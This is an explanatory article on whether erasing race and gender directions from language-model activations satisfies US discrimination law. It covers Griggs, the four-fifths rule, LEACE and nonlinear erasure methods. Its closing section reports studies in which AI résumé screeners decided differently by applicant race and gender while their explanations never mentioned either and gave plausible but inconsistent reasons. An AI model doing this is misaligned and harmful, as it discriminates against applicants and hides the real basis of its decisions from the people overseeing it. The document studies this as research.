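# Whether removing protected-attribute directions from language models satisfies discrimination law

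## What discrimination law tests, and what it means to remove a direction

Discrimination law in the United States bars employers and lenders from basing decisions on protected attributes such as race, sex and age. It also covers some rules that never mention a protected attribute but leave one group worse off than another. Both parts of the law apply when a computer makes the decision, and some employers and lenders now use language models for this. Researchers can find patterns inside a model that track an applicant's race or gender, and remove them before the model ranks anyone. Whether the removal satisfies the law depends on which part an applicant invokes.

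A hypothetical employer uses a language model to screen résumés for a supervisor's job. Its engineers send the model the same résumé twice, once under a name common among white Americans and once under a name common among Black Americans, and the second copy scores lower. They find the pattern in the model that tracks race, remove it and repeat the test. The two copies now score the same, whatever names the engineers try. The next month, the model passes 600 of 1,000 white applicants (60%) and 210 of 500 Black applicants (42%).

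These results are consistent because the edit stopped the names from affecting the model's output but did not make the two groups' résumés alike. The model still rewards something on which they differ, perhaps the college or the last job title. So the employer has good evidence that a decision doesn't change when only the applicant's race changes, but it still has to explain why the groups end up with different results.

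### Treatment and impact

*Disparate treatment* means treating someone differently because of a protected attribute. In US law it is intentional discrimination. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal statute on employment discrimination, forbids employers to disadvantage a person "because of such individual's race, color, religion, sex, or national origin". In *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel reads "because of" as a test of whether the outcome would have been different if the attribute had been different.

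The engineers' check, known as a *paired test*, comes close to that test. It compares decisions on two applications that are identical except for a sign of race or sex, usually the name. Social scientists ran such tests on human recruiters long before language models existed. Paired tests have limits as legal evidence. They cover only the signs the testers vary, so swapping names gives no information about how the model treats a degree from a historically Black college. They also measure what a model does, while a claim of disparate treatment concerns what an employer intended.

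The other branch, *disparate impact*, covers neutral practices that disadvantage a protected group and that the employer or lender cannot adequately justify, regardless of intent. Burrows (2026), in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, stresses that federal law forbids only unjustified disparate impact. Charlotte Burrows, who from 2021 to 2025 chaired the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces Title VII, holds that the rule covers AI hiring tools just as it covers any other screening method.

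A *proxy* is a neutral-looking feature that stands in for a protected attribute, and it falls between the two branches. A postcode can be a proxy for race, and a gap in employment can be one for sex. Some laws treat a feature as a proxy if it correlates with the protected attribute, while others require that someone chose it in order to discriminate.

Four federal statutes matter most for hiring and lending:

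- Title VII covers employment and protects race, color, religion, sex and national origin.
- The Age Discrimination in Employment Act of 1967 protects workers aged 40 and over.
- The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 covers lending of all kinds, and its list of protected attributes includes marital status and income from public assistance.
- The Fair Housing Act of 1968 covers the sale, rental and financing of homes, which brings in mortgages.

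### Griggs v. Duke Power

Disparate-impact law goes back to a case about Duke Power's station in Draper, North Carolina, which employed 95 people, 14 of them Black. Until 1965 the company let Black employees work only in its Labor Department. Even the best-paid job there earned less than the worst-paid job in any of the four other departments.

Title VII took effect on July 2, 1965. Duke Power gave up its open racial bar, but anyone who wanted to move out of Labor now needed a high school diploma, which most other departments had required since 1955. On the day the statute took effect, the company also began requiring new employees to pass two aptitude tests, as well as hold a diploma, to start anywhere except Labor. In September it let existing employees without a diploma qualify by passing two tests, the Wonderlic test of general intelligence and the Bennett test of mechanical comprehension.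 The pass marks were near the national median for high school graduates, so about half of all graduates would have failed. Thirteen of the 14 Black employees sued.

Neither requirement mentioned race, and the lower courts found that the company had applied both equally to everyone, but Black people were much less likely to meet them. A footnote in the opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, cites the 1960 census for North Carolina, in which 34% of white men and 12% of Black men had completed high school. It also reports that 58% of white candidates and 6% of Black candidates passed a set of tests that included the Wonderlic and the Bennett, though these figures come from a separate EEOC case and not from Duke Power's own staff. The justices thought the gap clearly resulted from North Carolina having sent the plaintiffs to segregated and inferior schools. In their view, the diploma rule carried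 the effects of that schooling into the workplace.

The federal appeals court had sided with the company on the central point because it saw no discriminatory purpose behind the requirements. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co* (1971), the Supreme Court reversed that part of the judgment without dissent. The justices did not dispute the finding on intent, and they took it as a sign of good faith that Duke Power paid two-thirds of the tuition for employees who wanted to finish high school. But Chief Justice Burger wrote that Title VII also forbids practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation", and that good intent does not excuse requirements that act as "built-in headwinds" for minority groups and do not measure ability to do the job.

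That last condition decided the case. Duke Power had never seriously studied whether diplomas or test scores predicted job performance. One of its vice presidents testified that the company judged that the requirements would improve the workforce in general. But white employees hired before the diploma rule continued to do their jobs well and win promotions. In the 16 months after July 1965, non-graduates made up nearly the same share of promoted white employees as of the white workforce as a whole.

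The Court still allowed employers to use tests, and Title VII did not require them to prefer a less qualified candidate because of race. But any test had to "measure the person for the job and not the person in the abstract".

In Griggs, Duke Power's diploma rule would have shut out exactly the same people if the company had blacked out the race and name on every personnel file. The diploma was a proxy for race only in the statistical sense, since no court found that the company had picked it to exclude anyone, but the company still lost. An employer that removes race from a language model is in much the same position as one that blacks out the files, if the model still scores applicants on features like the diploma.

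### The three steps of a disparate-impact claim

Griggs put the burden of justification on the employer. In 1989 the Supreme Court moved part of it, in a case about an Alaskan salmon cannery, *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio*. The cannery would have to produce some evidence of a business reason, but the workers would have to persuade the court that the reason failed. Congress overrode that part of the ruling in the Civil Rights Act of 1991 and wrote disparate impact into the text of Title VII. As the Office of Legal Counsel sets it out, a claim that gets as far as trial now has three steps:

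1. The applicant must show that the employer "uses a particular employment practice that causes a disparate impact" on a protected group.
2. The employer must then show that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity".
3. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt a *less discriminatory alternative*, another practice that serves the same purpose with a smaller disparity.

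The word "particular" in the first step comes from the cannery case, and Congress left that part of the ruling in place. The workers had shown that white staff held most of the better jobs and nonwhite staff held most of the jobs on the canning line. The Court held that this was not enough, because an unbalanced workforce can have many innocent causes. The workers had to identify the hiring practice that produced the imbalance. Identifying the practice is probably easier with a résumé screener, since the model's pass mark is one practice with a recorded result for every applicant. It is harder if recruiters see the score and then decide for themselves.

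Removing race from a model does little to help the employer at the second step. *Business necessity* concerns the link between the score and the job, and a model that does not use race can still score applicants on things that have no bearing on the work. Burrows asks of any screening device, "does it actually measure what the job requires?" Burrows cites a case that the EEOC resolved in 2021 for women whom a trucking company had rejected as drivers based on a test. The company had no evidence that the test related to driving trucks, which many of the women had already done successfully. It is less clear how strong the link must be. Title VII does not define "job related" or "business necessity", and much of the current argument over disparate impact is about how strict those requirements are.

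Editing could matter more at the third step. If an edited model picks equally good workers and narrows the gap between groups, applicants who sue over the unedited version can present the edited one as the less discriminatory alternative. An employer that has made the edit can answer that it already uses that alternative. Both arguments depend on the edit narrowing the gap. In the invented example, nothing shows that it did, because the engineers checked only whether names changed scores.

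### The four-fifths rule

A disparate-impact claim needs a disparity. A common rule of thumb for whether a disparity is large enough to deserve attention uses the *selection-rate ratio*, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most-selected group. A ratio below four-fifths, or 0.80, is a warning sign. For the invented employer, the ratio is 42% ÷ 60% = 0.70. To reach 0.80, the model would have had to pass 48% of the Black applicants, or 240 people instead of 210.

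The rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the EEOC and three other federal bodies adopted in 1978. It is a rule of thumb for enforcement agencies, not the legal test. Under the section that contains it, the EEOC's *Information on impact* (2010), agencies will "generally" regard a ratio below four-fifths as evidence of adverse impact. The same paragraph lists exceptions in both directions, so a ratio above four-fifths can still be evidence of adverse impact, and a ratio below it may not be.

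A ratio below the four-fifths threshold of 0.80 may be weak evidence of adverse impact when the numbers are small. If a model passes six of ten white applicants and two of five Black applicants, the ratio is 0.67, but one more Black applicant passing would make the rates equal. A ratio above 0.80 can still indicate adverse impact if the difference is significant both statistically and in practice, as can happen when an employer screens many applicants. With 10,000 applicants in each group and pass rates of 60% and 51%, the ratio is 0.85, but 900 fewer people from the second group pass, and chance would almost never produce a gap that large.

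The guidelines also direct agencies to start with the whole hiring process. If it shows no adverse impact, the EEOC and its partner agencies will usually not pursue one component, such as a résumé screen. This policy concerns which cases agencies bring, and the statute's first step still focuses on a particular practice.

The guidelines were still in effect in June 2026, but they may not last. The EEOC has put their rescission on its regulatory agenda, and the proposal has gone to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The National Law Review points out that a regulatory agenda states what an agency intends and does not change existing law.

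Federal agencies adopted narrower readings of the discrimination statutes in 2026, including in a new federal credit rule. The Justice Department advised the EEOC that disparate impact should create liability only where it suggests likely intent. The statutes remain in force, and workers can still bring disparate-impact claims, according to JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies*.

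### Activations and directions

A language model processes text in stages called layers. At each layer, it represents the text as a list of numbers, often several thousand long, called an *activation*. The model computes its answer from these lists, so anything about an applicant that affects the score has to affect the numbers at some layer.

Activations have thousands of dimensions, but two are enough to show the main idea. Suppose each activation has only two numbers, so we can plot every résumé as a dot on graph paper. A dot's horizontal position reflects how strongly the name suggests that the applicant is Black or white, and its height reflects education. If we plot the same résumé under two names, one suggesting a Black applicant and the other a white applicant, the two dots have the same height but different horizontal positions. The arrow from one dot to the other gives the race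 *direction*, the line along which race varies while everything else stays the same.

Removing the direction moves every dot sideways into a single column without changing its height. The two copies of the résumé now sit on the same spot, so anything the model computes from that spot is the same for both, and the paired test finds no difference. This is the simplest form of *concept erasure*, which means changing a model's representations so that a chosen concept can no longer be read from them.

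But the dots' heights have not changed. If fewer Black applicants than white applicants have diplomas, as in North Carolina in 1960, the Black applicants' dots are lower in the column on average. A model that passes every applicant whose dot is above a certain height will still pass the two groups at different rates. This happened with the invented employer, and Duke Power's diploma rule worked the same way.

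Engineers could instead use all the real applicants and draw the arrow from one group's average position to the other's. This arrow slants because the groups differ in education as well as in names. Sliding every dot along the slant brings the two averages together, which may well narrow the gap in pass rates. It may not close the gap, because pass rates also depend on how the dots are spread around each average.

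But the slanted edit also squeezes together people with different levels of education, so the model loses some information that may be relevant to the job. And it no longer guarantees that two copies of one résumé will get the same score in a paired test. The copies differed straight across the page, so sliding them along a slant leaves them apart, and the model can still score them differently. On this sheet of paper, no single arrow satisfies both legal tests unless the groups have the same average education.

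A real model may encode race along several directions and at several layers, and later layers can combine what is left after removal in ways that no single direction captures. Finding no trace of race at one layer is therefore weak evidence about the final decision, so engineers have to test the decisions themselves, using paired applications and real pools of applicants.

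## Erasing gender from online biographies

Researchers usually test concept erasure on a task that resembles recruitment, in which a program predicts a person's occupation from a short online biography. For *Bias in Bios* (2019), which introduced the task, De-Arteaga and colleagues collected biographies from the web and labeled each with one of 28 occupations and a gender, male or female. Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, count 399,423 biographies in the version still in circulation. About 54% describe men, so the chance level for recovering gender is about 54%, the accuracy of a program that always answers "male".

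In most of the experiments, BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, turns each biography into an activation of 768 numbers at its last layer. A much simpler classifier then predicts the occupation from those numbers. Erasure edits the numbers before they reach the classifier and usually leaves BERT itself unchanged.

Saillenfest and Lemberger's classifiers recovered gender from the unedited activations 99.4% of the time. When De-Arteaga and colleagues deleted names and pronouns from the text, some bias remained because other words also correlate with gender.

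Suppose a recruiter uses the occupation classifier to look for surgeons. Of 100 surgeons, 15 are women, and the classifier recognises 60% of the women and 80% of the men. The recruiter finds 9 women and 68 men, so women's share falls from 15% to under 12%. The difference between the two recognition rates, here 20 percentage points, is the *true-positive gap*. To get one figure for all 28 occupations, researchers square the gaps, average them and take the square root.

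The true-positive gap is measured only among people who are surgeons, so it differs from the selection-rate ratio in the four-fifths rule. A flawless classifier would have no true-positive gap but would still label more men than women as surgeons, because more surgeons are men. A disparate-impact claim starts from this difference in selection rates, which *demographic parity* (equal rates of favourable decisions across groups) would remove.

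### Iterative nullspace projection

In 2020, Ravfogel and colleagues proposed a method called iterative nullspace projection in *Null It Out*. It starts from a linear classifier for gender, which multiplies each number in an activation *x* by a weight, adds up the results and answers "female" if the total is high enough. The weights form a vector *w*, and this vector is a direction in the space of activations. The method has three steps:

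1. Train a linear classifier to predict gender and take its weights *w*.
2. Replace every activation *x* with *Px*, where P = I − wwᵀ / (wᵀw).
3. Train a new classifier on the edited activations and repeat, until a new classifier does no better than chance.

In the formula, I is the matrix that leaves a vector unchanged, and wwᵀ / (wᵀw) gives the part of *x* that lies along *w*. Multiplying *x* by P subtracts that part. The old classifier's total, before any constant is added, is then zero for every biography, so it can't distinguish men's biographies from women's.

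A new classifier can often still predict gender after one round of removal, because many of the 768 numbers contain overlapping information about gender and one set of weights rarely captures all of it. The method therefore needs several rounds, and each round deletes a dimension along with any other information it held. In *LEACE* (2023), Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues measured the damage when removing a different concept, part of speech, which had 18 categories. Twenty rounds removed 360 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and a linear classifier could still predict part of speech better than always guessing the most common category.

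### LEACE

Belrose and colleagues replaced the loop with a single formula, which removed 17 dimensions in the same test. They called it least-squares concept erasure, or LEACE:

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

Here μ is the average activation over all the biographies. The computation goes as follows:

1. Subtract μ from the activation and multiply by W, which stretches and rotates the data so that they vary equally in every direction. Statisticians call this whitening.
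2. Apply P, which keeps only the part of the result that correlates with gender. (This P is a different matrix from the one in nullspace projection.)
3. Undo the whitening with W⁺ and subtract the outcome from the original activation.

With only two groups, the formula reduces to something easier to picture:

r(x) = x − δ · [δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)] / [δᵀΣ⁻¹δ]

The vector δ is women's average activation minus men's, and the covariance matrix Σ records how the 768 numbers vary together. The fraction scores how female each biography reads, on a scale where women average exactly one point more than men. LEACE multiplies δ by this score and subtracts the result from the activation. On average, this moves women's activations further than men's by the length of δ, which makes the two averages equal. The shift corresponds to the slanted arrow in the graph-paper example, but in 768 dimensions. Affine concept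 editing, a related method, sets every activation's position along a direction to a fixed neutral value.

Belrose and colleagues include a small example with four data points, which can be read as four biographies with two numbers each. The first number is unrelated to gender, and the second equals the first plus 1 for women and minus 1 for men. The two women are at (1, 2) and (−1, 0), and the two men are at (1, 0) and (−1, −2). Setting the second number to zero for everyone removes gender and moves the points by an average squared distance of 2. LEACE instead replaces the second number with a copy of the first. This also removes gender, but it moves the points by an average squared distance of only 1 because it keeps what the second number had in common with the first. Belrose and colleagues proved that no other linear edit equalises the averages for women and men with a smaller change.

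LEACE, like any slanted edit, doesn't guarantee a clean paired test, because δ also reflects differences in occupation between the men and women in the data.

### Why equal averages defeat linear classifiers

A linear score has the form s = w·x + b, where *x* is the activation, *w* holds the weights and *b* is a constant. A group's average score equals the score of its average activation, because averaging before or after applying the formula gives the same result. So if men and women have the same average activation, every linear score has the same average for both.

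Equal averages also mean that no linear classifier can achieve a lower loss than the best constant guess. The loss is the penalty for bad guesses that training minimises, and the standard losses are convex. This means that the average loss over a spread of scores is at least as high as the loss from giving everyone the average score. Replacing each person's score with their group's average therefore can't raise the loss. Since the two groups have the same average, everyone then gets the same score, which is a constant guess. If the averages differ at all, some linear classifier can achieve a lower loss than any constant guess.

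Belrose and colleagues found that LEACE reduced linear recovery of gender from the biographies to chance. The occupation classifier's accuracy fell from 79.3% to 77.3%, while its true-positive gap between women and men fell from 0.198 to 0.084. The edit also reduced the correlation between the advantage for women in an occupation and the share of women in that occupation, from 0.867 to 0.392.

However, when Belrose and colleagues refitted the occupation classifier to the edited activations, accuracy recovered slightly, to 78.1%, and the gap rose to 0.158, which undid most of the improvement. An employer that erases gender and then retrains its hiring model on the edited activations would be doing much the same thing.

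This is consistent with the proof, which concerns averages over all men and all women, while the true-positive gap compares men and women within an occupation. Suppose 20% of women and 5% of men in a balanced data set are nurses, and a "nurse" score is 1 for every nurse and 0 for everyone else. The average score is then 0.20 for women and 0.05 for men. Lowering every woman's score by 0.075 and raising every man's by the same amount brings both averages to 0.125. But female nurses now score 0.925 and male nurses 1.075, so the edit has created a gap between nurses who previously had the same score.

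### Equal averages with unequal pass rates

Belrose and colleagues show that linear erasure is equivalent to statistical parity for every linear predictor, which they define as equal average scores across groups. But an employer passes the people who score above a cut-off, and the share of each group above it also depends on how widely that group's scores spread.

Suppose that after a perfect linear erasure, both groups' scores follow bell curves with an average of 0. The standard deviation, which measures spread, is 1 in group A and 0.8 in group B. This could happen if people in group B have more similar careers, or if the model captures less detail about them.

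| Cut-off | Group A passes | Group B passes | Selection-rate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 31% | 27% | 0.86 |
| 1.28 | 10% | 5.5% | 0.55 |
| 2.33 | 1% | 0.2% | 0.18 |

At a cut-off of 1.28, an employer with 1,000 applicants from each group passes about 100 from group A and 55 from group B. The four-fifths rule requires at least 80 from group B. The model fails the rule even though no linear classifier trained in the usual way can learn anything about group membership from these scores. In this example, the ratio of group B's pass rate to group A's drops below 0.80 once the employer passes less than about a quarter of group A. Employers that screen hundreds of people for a few interviews pass a much smaller share than that.

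The example also shows that the theorem concerns the loss, not the share of right answers. Suppose the groups are the same size, and a rule uses only a linear score and a cut-off, guessing "group A" for anyone above 1.28 and "group B" for everyone else. It is right about 52% of the time, slightly better than a coin toss.

Engineers can match the spreads as well as the averages. Saillenfest and Lemberger cite a 2024 method by Singh and colleagues that does this with a closed formula. If scores follow a bell curve, matching both equalises pass rates at every cut-off. Real scores can be lopsided or have several peaks, in which case the tails can still differ.

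### Recovering gender after linear erasure

A nonlinear classifier can use differences between groups that don't show up in their averages. In the bell-curve example, it could square each score, and the squares average 1 in group A and 0.64 in group B.

Researchers had evidence of this problem before LEACE existed. Gonen and Goldberg's *Lipstick on a Pig* (2019) examined word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent single words, after two methods had supposedly removed their gender bias. The methods had removed one direction, but words that had leaned male before the edit still sat close to one another, as did words that had leaned female, and a classifier could largely tell the two groups apart.

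Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell proved in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (2023) that, under certain assumptions, a linear classifier with two possible answers can't recover an erased concept such as gender, but that even a linear classifier sometimes can if it has more than two.

The bell curves show how this can happen. Suppose a model sorts applicants into "strong", "average" and "weak" by picking the largest of three totals, *s*, 1.28 and −*s*. Each total has the same average in both groups, but the model labels someone "average" whenever *s* lies between −1.28 and 1.28, which covers 80% of group A and 89% of group B. The labels therefore reveal something about the group, even though the average of each total does not. This can happen in many ways in the biography task, where the model chooses among 28 occupations. Belrose and colleagues acknowledge that another classifier,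 run on the occupation probabilities, can extract the information they removed.

### Full independence

To get equal pass rates at every cut-off, engineers have to match the groups' whole distributions. If edited activations are statistically independent of gender, men's and women's activations follow the same distribution. Any rule that uses only the activation, however complicated, then passes the same share of each group, which satisfies demographic parity and gives a selection-rate ratio of 1.

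The condition "looks only at the activation" is hard to meet. Parity can fail if a recruiter also reads the résumé, or if the employer combines the model's score with a test result. It can also fail inside the model, because later layers can pick up gender from parts of the text whose activations nobody edited. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) edits the last layer in its text-generation experiments because later layers partly undo an earlier edit.

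Belrose and colleagues had tried to deal with this by erasing at every layer. Because an edit at one layer changes all the later ones, they fitted LEACE to the first layer, ran the edited activations forward to the next, and repeated the process through the model. They tested this on parts of speech, not gender. It raised the prediction error of LLaMA 7B, a 2023 model from Meta, from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while erasing random directions had almost no effect. Erasing a concept at every layer can therefore make a model's predictions much worse if the model relies on that concept.

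The independence also has to hold for actual applicants. Engineers fit an edit to one set of biographies or résumés, and some dependence may return in an applicant pool with a different mix of careers.

### Nonlinear erasure in 2025 and 2026

Four recent methods aim for independence, or something close to it. Saillenfest and Lemberger's LEOPARD looks for a set of dimensions in which the distributions for men and women match, and discards the others. The user chooses how many dimensions to keep. The stronger version first uses a LEACE-style edit to equalise the averages for the two groups.

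With 50 dimensions left, a nonlinear classifier recovered gender 54.1% of the time, which is almost exactly chance. Accuracy at predicting occupation fell from 79.5% to 54.1%. The gap in demographic parity also fell, but only from 0.57 to 0.29. Saillenfest and Lemberger compute this gap by finding the difference between the shares of men and women assigned to each occupation, then adding these differences across all 28 occupations. Half the total is the share of one group that would need a different predicted occupation for the two groups to match. That share fell from about 28% to about 15%.

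I would expect many engineers to read 54.1% as proof that gender was gone, so the remaining gap matters.

Accuracy is a crude measure of how much an activation reveals about gender. A classifier that guesses "male" by default becomes more accurate only where the evidence is strong enough to change its guess, but many weaker hints can shift the pass rates without changing any guesses.

Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, argue that earlier methods looked better than they were because researchers tested them with weak classifiers. They tested each edited set of activations with ten classifiers of two types and reported the result from the most accurate one. In one check, neural networks did no better than chance, while a support vector machine, another standard type of classifier, reached about 80%. When they compressed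 the activations into fewer dimensions, the neural networks did about as well as the support vector machine. In these tests, after the best earlier method had been applied to the biographies, classifiers could still recover gender with accuracy 8 points above chance from the standard BERT and 14 points above chance from a BERT further trained on occupations.

Akbari and colleagues' own method, Obliviator, trains a series of small neural networks to reduce a measure of dependence called HSIC. With suitable settings, HSIC is zero only when two quantities are independent. Between rounds, Obliviator rearranges the activations to make information about occupation easier to keep. They report that the method reduces gender recovery to chance, and that the true-positive gap on the biographies fell from 0.157 to 0.046.

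Demographic parity improved much less. Akbari and colleagues average the parity gap over the 28 occupations, whereas Saillenfest and Lemberger sum it. When summed, Akbari and colleagues' gap fell from 0.57 before erasure to 0.41 after. They note that full independence from gender would have brought the gap close to zero, so the edited activations behind the 0.41 figure still carried information about gender.

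Simai and colleagues instead use two neural networks. One compresses the activation into a code of 512 numbers, and the other rebuilds the activation from the code and the person's gender. Since the second network receives the gender separately, the code doesn't need to contain it, and training adds a penalty based on HSIC for gender information in the code. With BERT, the code kept about 74% occupation accuracy at about 56% gender recovery. At the same level of gender recovery, Obliviator kept 56% occupation accuracy, or 61% when it could use the occupation labels during erasure.

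Simai and colleagues also tested directly for independence, using tweets labeled by dialect as a stand-in for race. The test detected no dependence in samples of 1,000 tweets, but with 5,000 it detected dependence in 13 of 20 samples on one task and 10 of 20 on the other. A large employer could have enough applicants for the remaining dependence to be detectable. They write that erasure "is not a fairness guarantee", and they report fairness results after erasure only for tweets, so its effect on parity in the biographies is unknown.

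The fourth method, *KINDER* (Mogharabin, Kaplan and colleagues, 2026), is more like LEACE. It converts each activation into a long list of nonlinear features, then removes the directions along which the groups' averages differ. The simplest version equalises the groups' averages on those features, and more elaborate versions also match their spreads. The features become independent of group membership only in the statistics that the user chose to match.

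On the biographies, KINDER raised occupation accuracy from 80.9% to 81.9% and reduced the true-positive gap from 0.162 to 0.152. LEACE did slightly better on the gap. KINDER did better on the occupation with the largest gap, but the gap there was still 41.5 points, down from 47.3. Mogharabin and colleagues chose their settings for accuracy, which may partly explain the modest gains in fairness.

| Activations | Gender recovery | Occupation accuracy | True-positive gap | Parity gap, summed |
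|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, no edit | 99.4% | 79.5% | 0.156 | 0.57 |
| LEOPARD, 250 dimensions | – | 70.1% | 0.106 | 0.40 |
| LEOPARD, 50 dimensions | 54.1% | 54.1% | 0.082 | 0.29 |
| Obliviator | – | – | 0.046 | 0.41 |
| Simai and colleagues' code | about 56% | about 74% | – | – |
| LEACE, in the KINDER comparison | – | 80.7% | 0.145 | – |
| KINDER | – | 81.9% | 0.152 | – |

The rows come from separate experiments with different classifiers, so small differences between them mean little. None of the parity gaps is near zero. The models are small or old by the standards of late 2026. Akbari and colleagues and Simai and colleagues tested erasure on the biographies with models other than BERT, but only GPT-2, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and a 1-billion-parameter Llama.

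### What parity costs

Some loss of accuracy is unavoidable when the groups actually differ in the outcome the model predicts. Zhao and Gordon proved this in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (2019). If a model gives favourable decisions to the same share of both groups, the two groups' error rates must add up to at least the difference between their base rates, where a group's base rate is the share of its members for whom the favourable decision would be correct.

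To prove this, suppose a share *b* of a group would repay a loan (the group's base rate), and the lender approves a share *p*. If *p* is smaller than *b*, the lender must reject some people who would have repaid, and they make up at least *b* − *p* of the group. If *p* is larger, it must approve some people who will default, and they make up at least *p* − *b*. Either way, the error rate is at least the distance between *b* and *p*. Under exact parity, *p* is the same for both groups. The distances from *p* to the two base rates add up to at least the distance between the base rates, so the two groups' error rates do too.

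With repayment rates of 90% and 80%, the two groups' error rates must add up to at least 10 percentage points. The lender can choose how to divide the errors between the groups. If it approves 90% of both groups, it lends to at least 100 of every 1,000 applicants in the second group who will default. If it approves 80% of both, it turns down at least 100 of every 1,000 in the first group who would have repaid. If it approves 85% of both, it makes at least 50 errors per 1,000 applicants in each group.

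This result sets only a minimum for errors, and a real lender's errors may already be well above it. A model that is wrong about 15% of each group has error rates that add up to 30 points, so a minimum of 10 doesn't show that parity would increase its errors. The four-fifths rule also doesn't require exact parity. A lender that predicted repayment perfectly would approve 90% of one group and 80% of the other, a ratio of 0.89, which clears the 0.8 threshold without any editing.

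The same reasoning gives a rough limit on accuracy for the biographies. If men's and women's true occupations differ as much as BERT's predictions do, exact parity would require the two groups' error rates to add up to about 28 points, and overall accuracy could not exceed about 87%. The unedited classifier scores only about 80%, so this limit alone can't explain LEOPARD's fall to 54%. Simai and colleagues reached 74% at a similar level of gender recovery, which suggests that much of LEOPARD's loss came from the method. Akbari and colleagues suggest that the loss also depends on the underlying model. With DeepSeek's activations and the occupation labels, Obliviator could reduce gender recovery to chance with only a mild loss of accuracy.

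Erasure lowers accuracy more when the protected attribute and the outcome overlap. Akbari and colleagues varied the overlap in a set of tweets, again erasing dialect, while the task was to tell happy tweets from sad ones. When each dialect made up half of the happy tweets and half of the sad ones, erasing dialect until it could be recovered only 55% of the time lowered accuracy by less than one point. When 80% of happy tweets were in African-American English and 80% of sad ones in Standard American English, the same level of erasure lowered accuracy from 72.4% to 57.8%. They attribute this to the skewed sample, which distorts the estimate of dependence. Dialect and mood probably also carry much of the same information in such a sample, so removing dialect removes much of the information about mood.

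These losses matter to an applicant who proposes an edited model as a less discriminatory alternative, because the alternative has to serve the employer's purpose. LEACE's two-point drop would be much easier to defend than a drop from 80% to 54%, which would be hard to defend, but its guarantee is weaker.

### Keeping the information that the task needs

Linear erasure can accidentally discard useful information. If nurses in the data are mostly women, the arrow δ points partly towards nursing, and moving activations along it makes nurses harder to distinguish from everyone else. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters tried to prevent this in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025). Their method, SPLINCE, equalises the groups' average activations, as LEACE does, and also keeps the covariance between the activations and the occupation labels unchanged. Among the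 linear edits that meet both conditions, SPLINCE makes the smallest change. No edit can meet both if the same direction carries occupation and gender.

The benefit of SPLINCE over LEACE depends on keeping the old occupation classifier. A linear score on an edited activation, w·Px, is also a linear score on the original activation, with weights Pᵀw. Both methods leave the same set of scores available, namely all those with the same average for men and women. Retraining a linear classifier from scratch therefore gives the same predictions after either method, unless the training penalises large weights. SPLINCE also doesn't equalise the spread of scores between men and women, so an employer using it can still pass 10% of one group and 5.5% of the other.

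## Editing race and gender out of models that screen résumés

In the biography experiments, researchers edited BERT's activations and passed them to a separate classifier. An employer can instead give a language model the résumé and some details of the job and ask it directly whether to interview the applicant. Erasure is harder in this case because the model keeps computing after the edit, and because employers write very different prompts.

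Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested such an edit in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*. They took 111 real résumés from information technology workers and varied the name, pronouns and email address to suggest a Black or white man or woman. The model acted as a screening agent and answered yes or no to whether each candidate should get an interview. Most of the interview rates are based on about 222 answers per group, so one percentage point is roughly two answers.

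They tested closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and four open ones: Mistral Small (24 billion parameters), Gemma-2 (27 billion), and two versions of Gemma-3 (12 billion and 27 billion). They edited only the open models. Editing requires access to a model's weights, as *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) points out, so an employer that uses a closed model can change little except the prompt.

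### Gaps that appeared with realistic prompts

Every prompt contained one of four instructions against bias. One reminded the model that discrimination is illegal, and another forbade discrimination for or against historically disadvantaged groups. The instructions seemed to work when the prompt was short and generic, and the open models' average interview rates for Black and white applicants differed by less than 2 percentage points.

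Karvonen and Marks then added the company's name, the job's location, and text about company culture from Meta's public careers page, as a real employer might. They kept the résumés and the instructions against bias the same. Mistral's interview rate was now 11.6 percentage points higher for Black applicants than for white applicants, averaged over the four instructions. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash also favoured Black applicants, by 6 to 9 points. Some gaps reached 15 points under individual instructions.

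Whenever realistic details produced a clear gap, it favoured Black over white applicants and women over men, though the gender gaps were generally smaller. The gaps were about as large after Karvonen and Marks deleted language about diversity from Meta's text that could have explained their direction. The gaps also favoured the same groups with text from General Motors and Palantir.

The size of the gap changed unpredictably with the wording of the prompt. Gemini favoured Black applicants by about 8 points when it answered only yes or no. When it had to give a sentence or two of reasoning first, the gap almost disappeared. It returned to about 7 points when the prompt added that only the top 10% of applicants should get an interview. An employer that reworded its prompt would therefore need to test again.

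A gap of a few points can also be a large disparity when an employer interviews few people. Under one of the selective prompts, GPT-4o accepted 6.3% of white applicants and 12.6% of Black applicants, though the two groups had identical résumés. The gap is 6.3 points, but the selection-rate ratio is 0.50, far below the four-fifths threshold.

### Explanations that left out race and gender

An employer may not be able to catch this by reading the model's reasons. In conditions where the interview rates clearly differed, Karvonen and Marks searched the explanations for keywords and had GPT-4o review them, and found none that mentioned race or gender. They also checked 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet, using its built-in reasoning, changed its decision with the applicant's identity, and again found no mention of either.

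In one case Claude accepted a résumé under the name Tamika Williams and rejected it under the name Todd Baker. In both explanations, Claude noted the applicant's long experience and military background. It treated those skills as transferable when it accepted Williams, but cited a lack of recent experience at technology companies when it rejected Baker. Each explanation looks reasonable on its own, so a recruiter who saw only one would have no reason to be suspicious.

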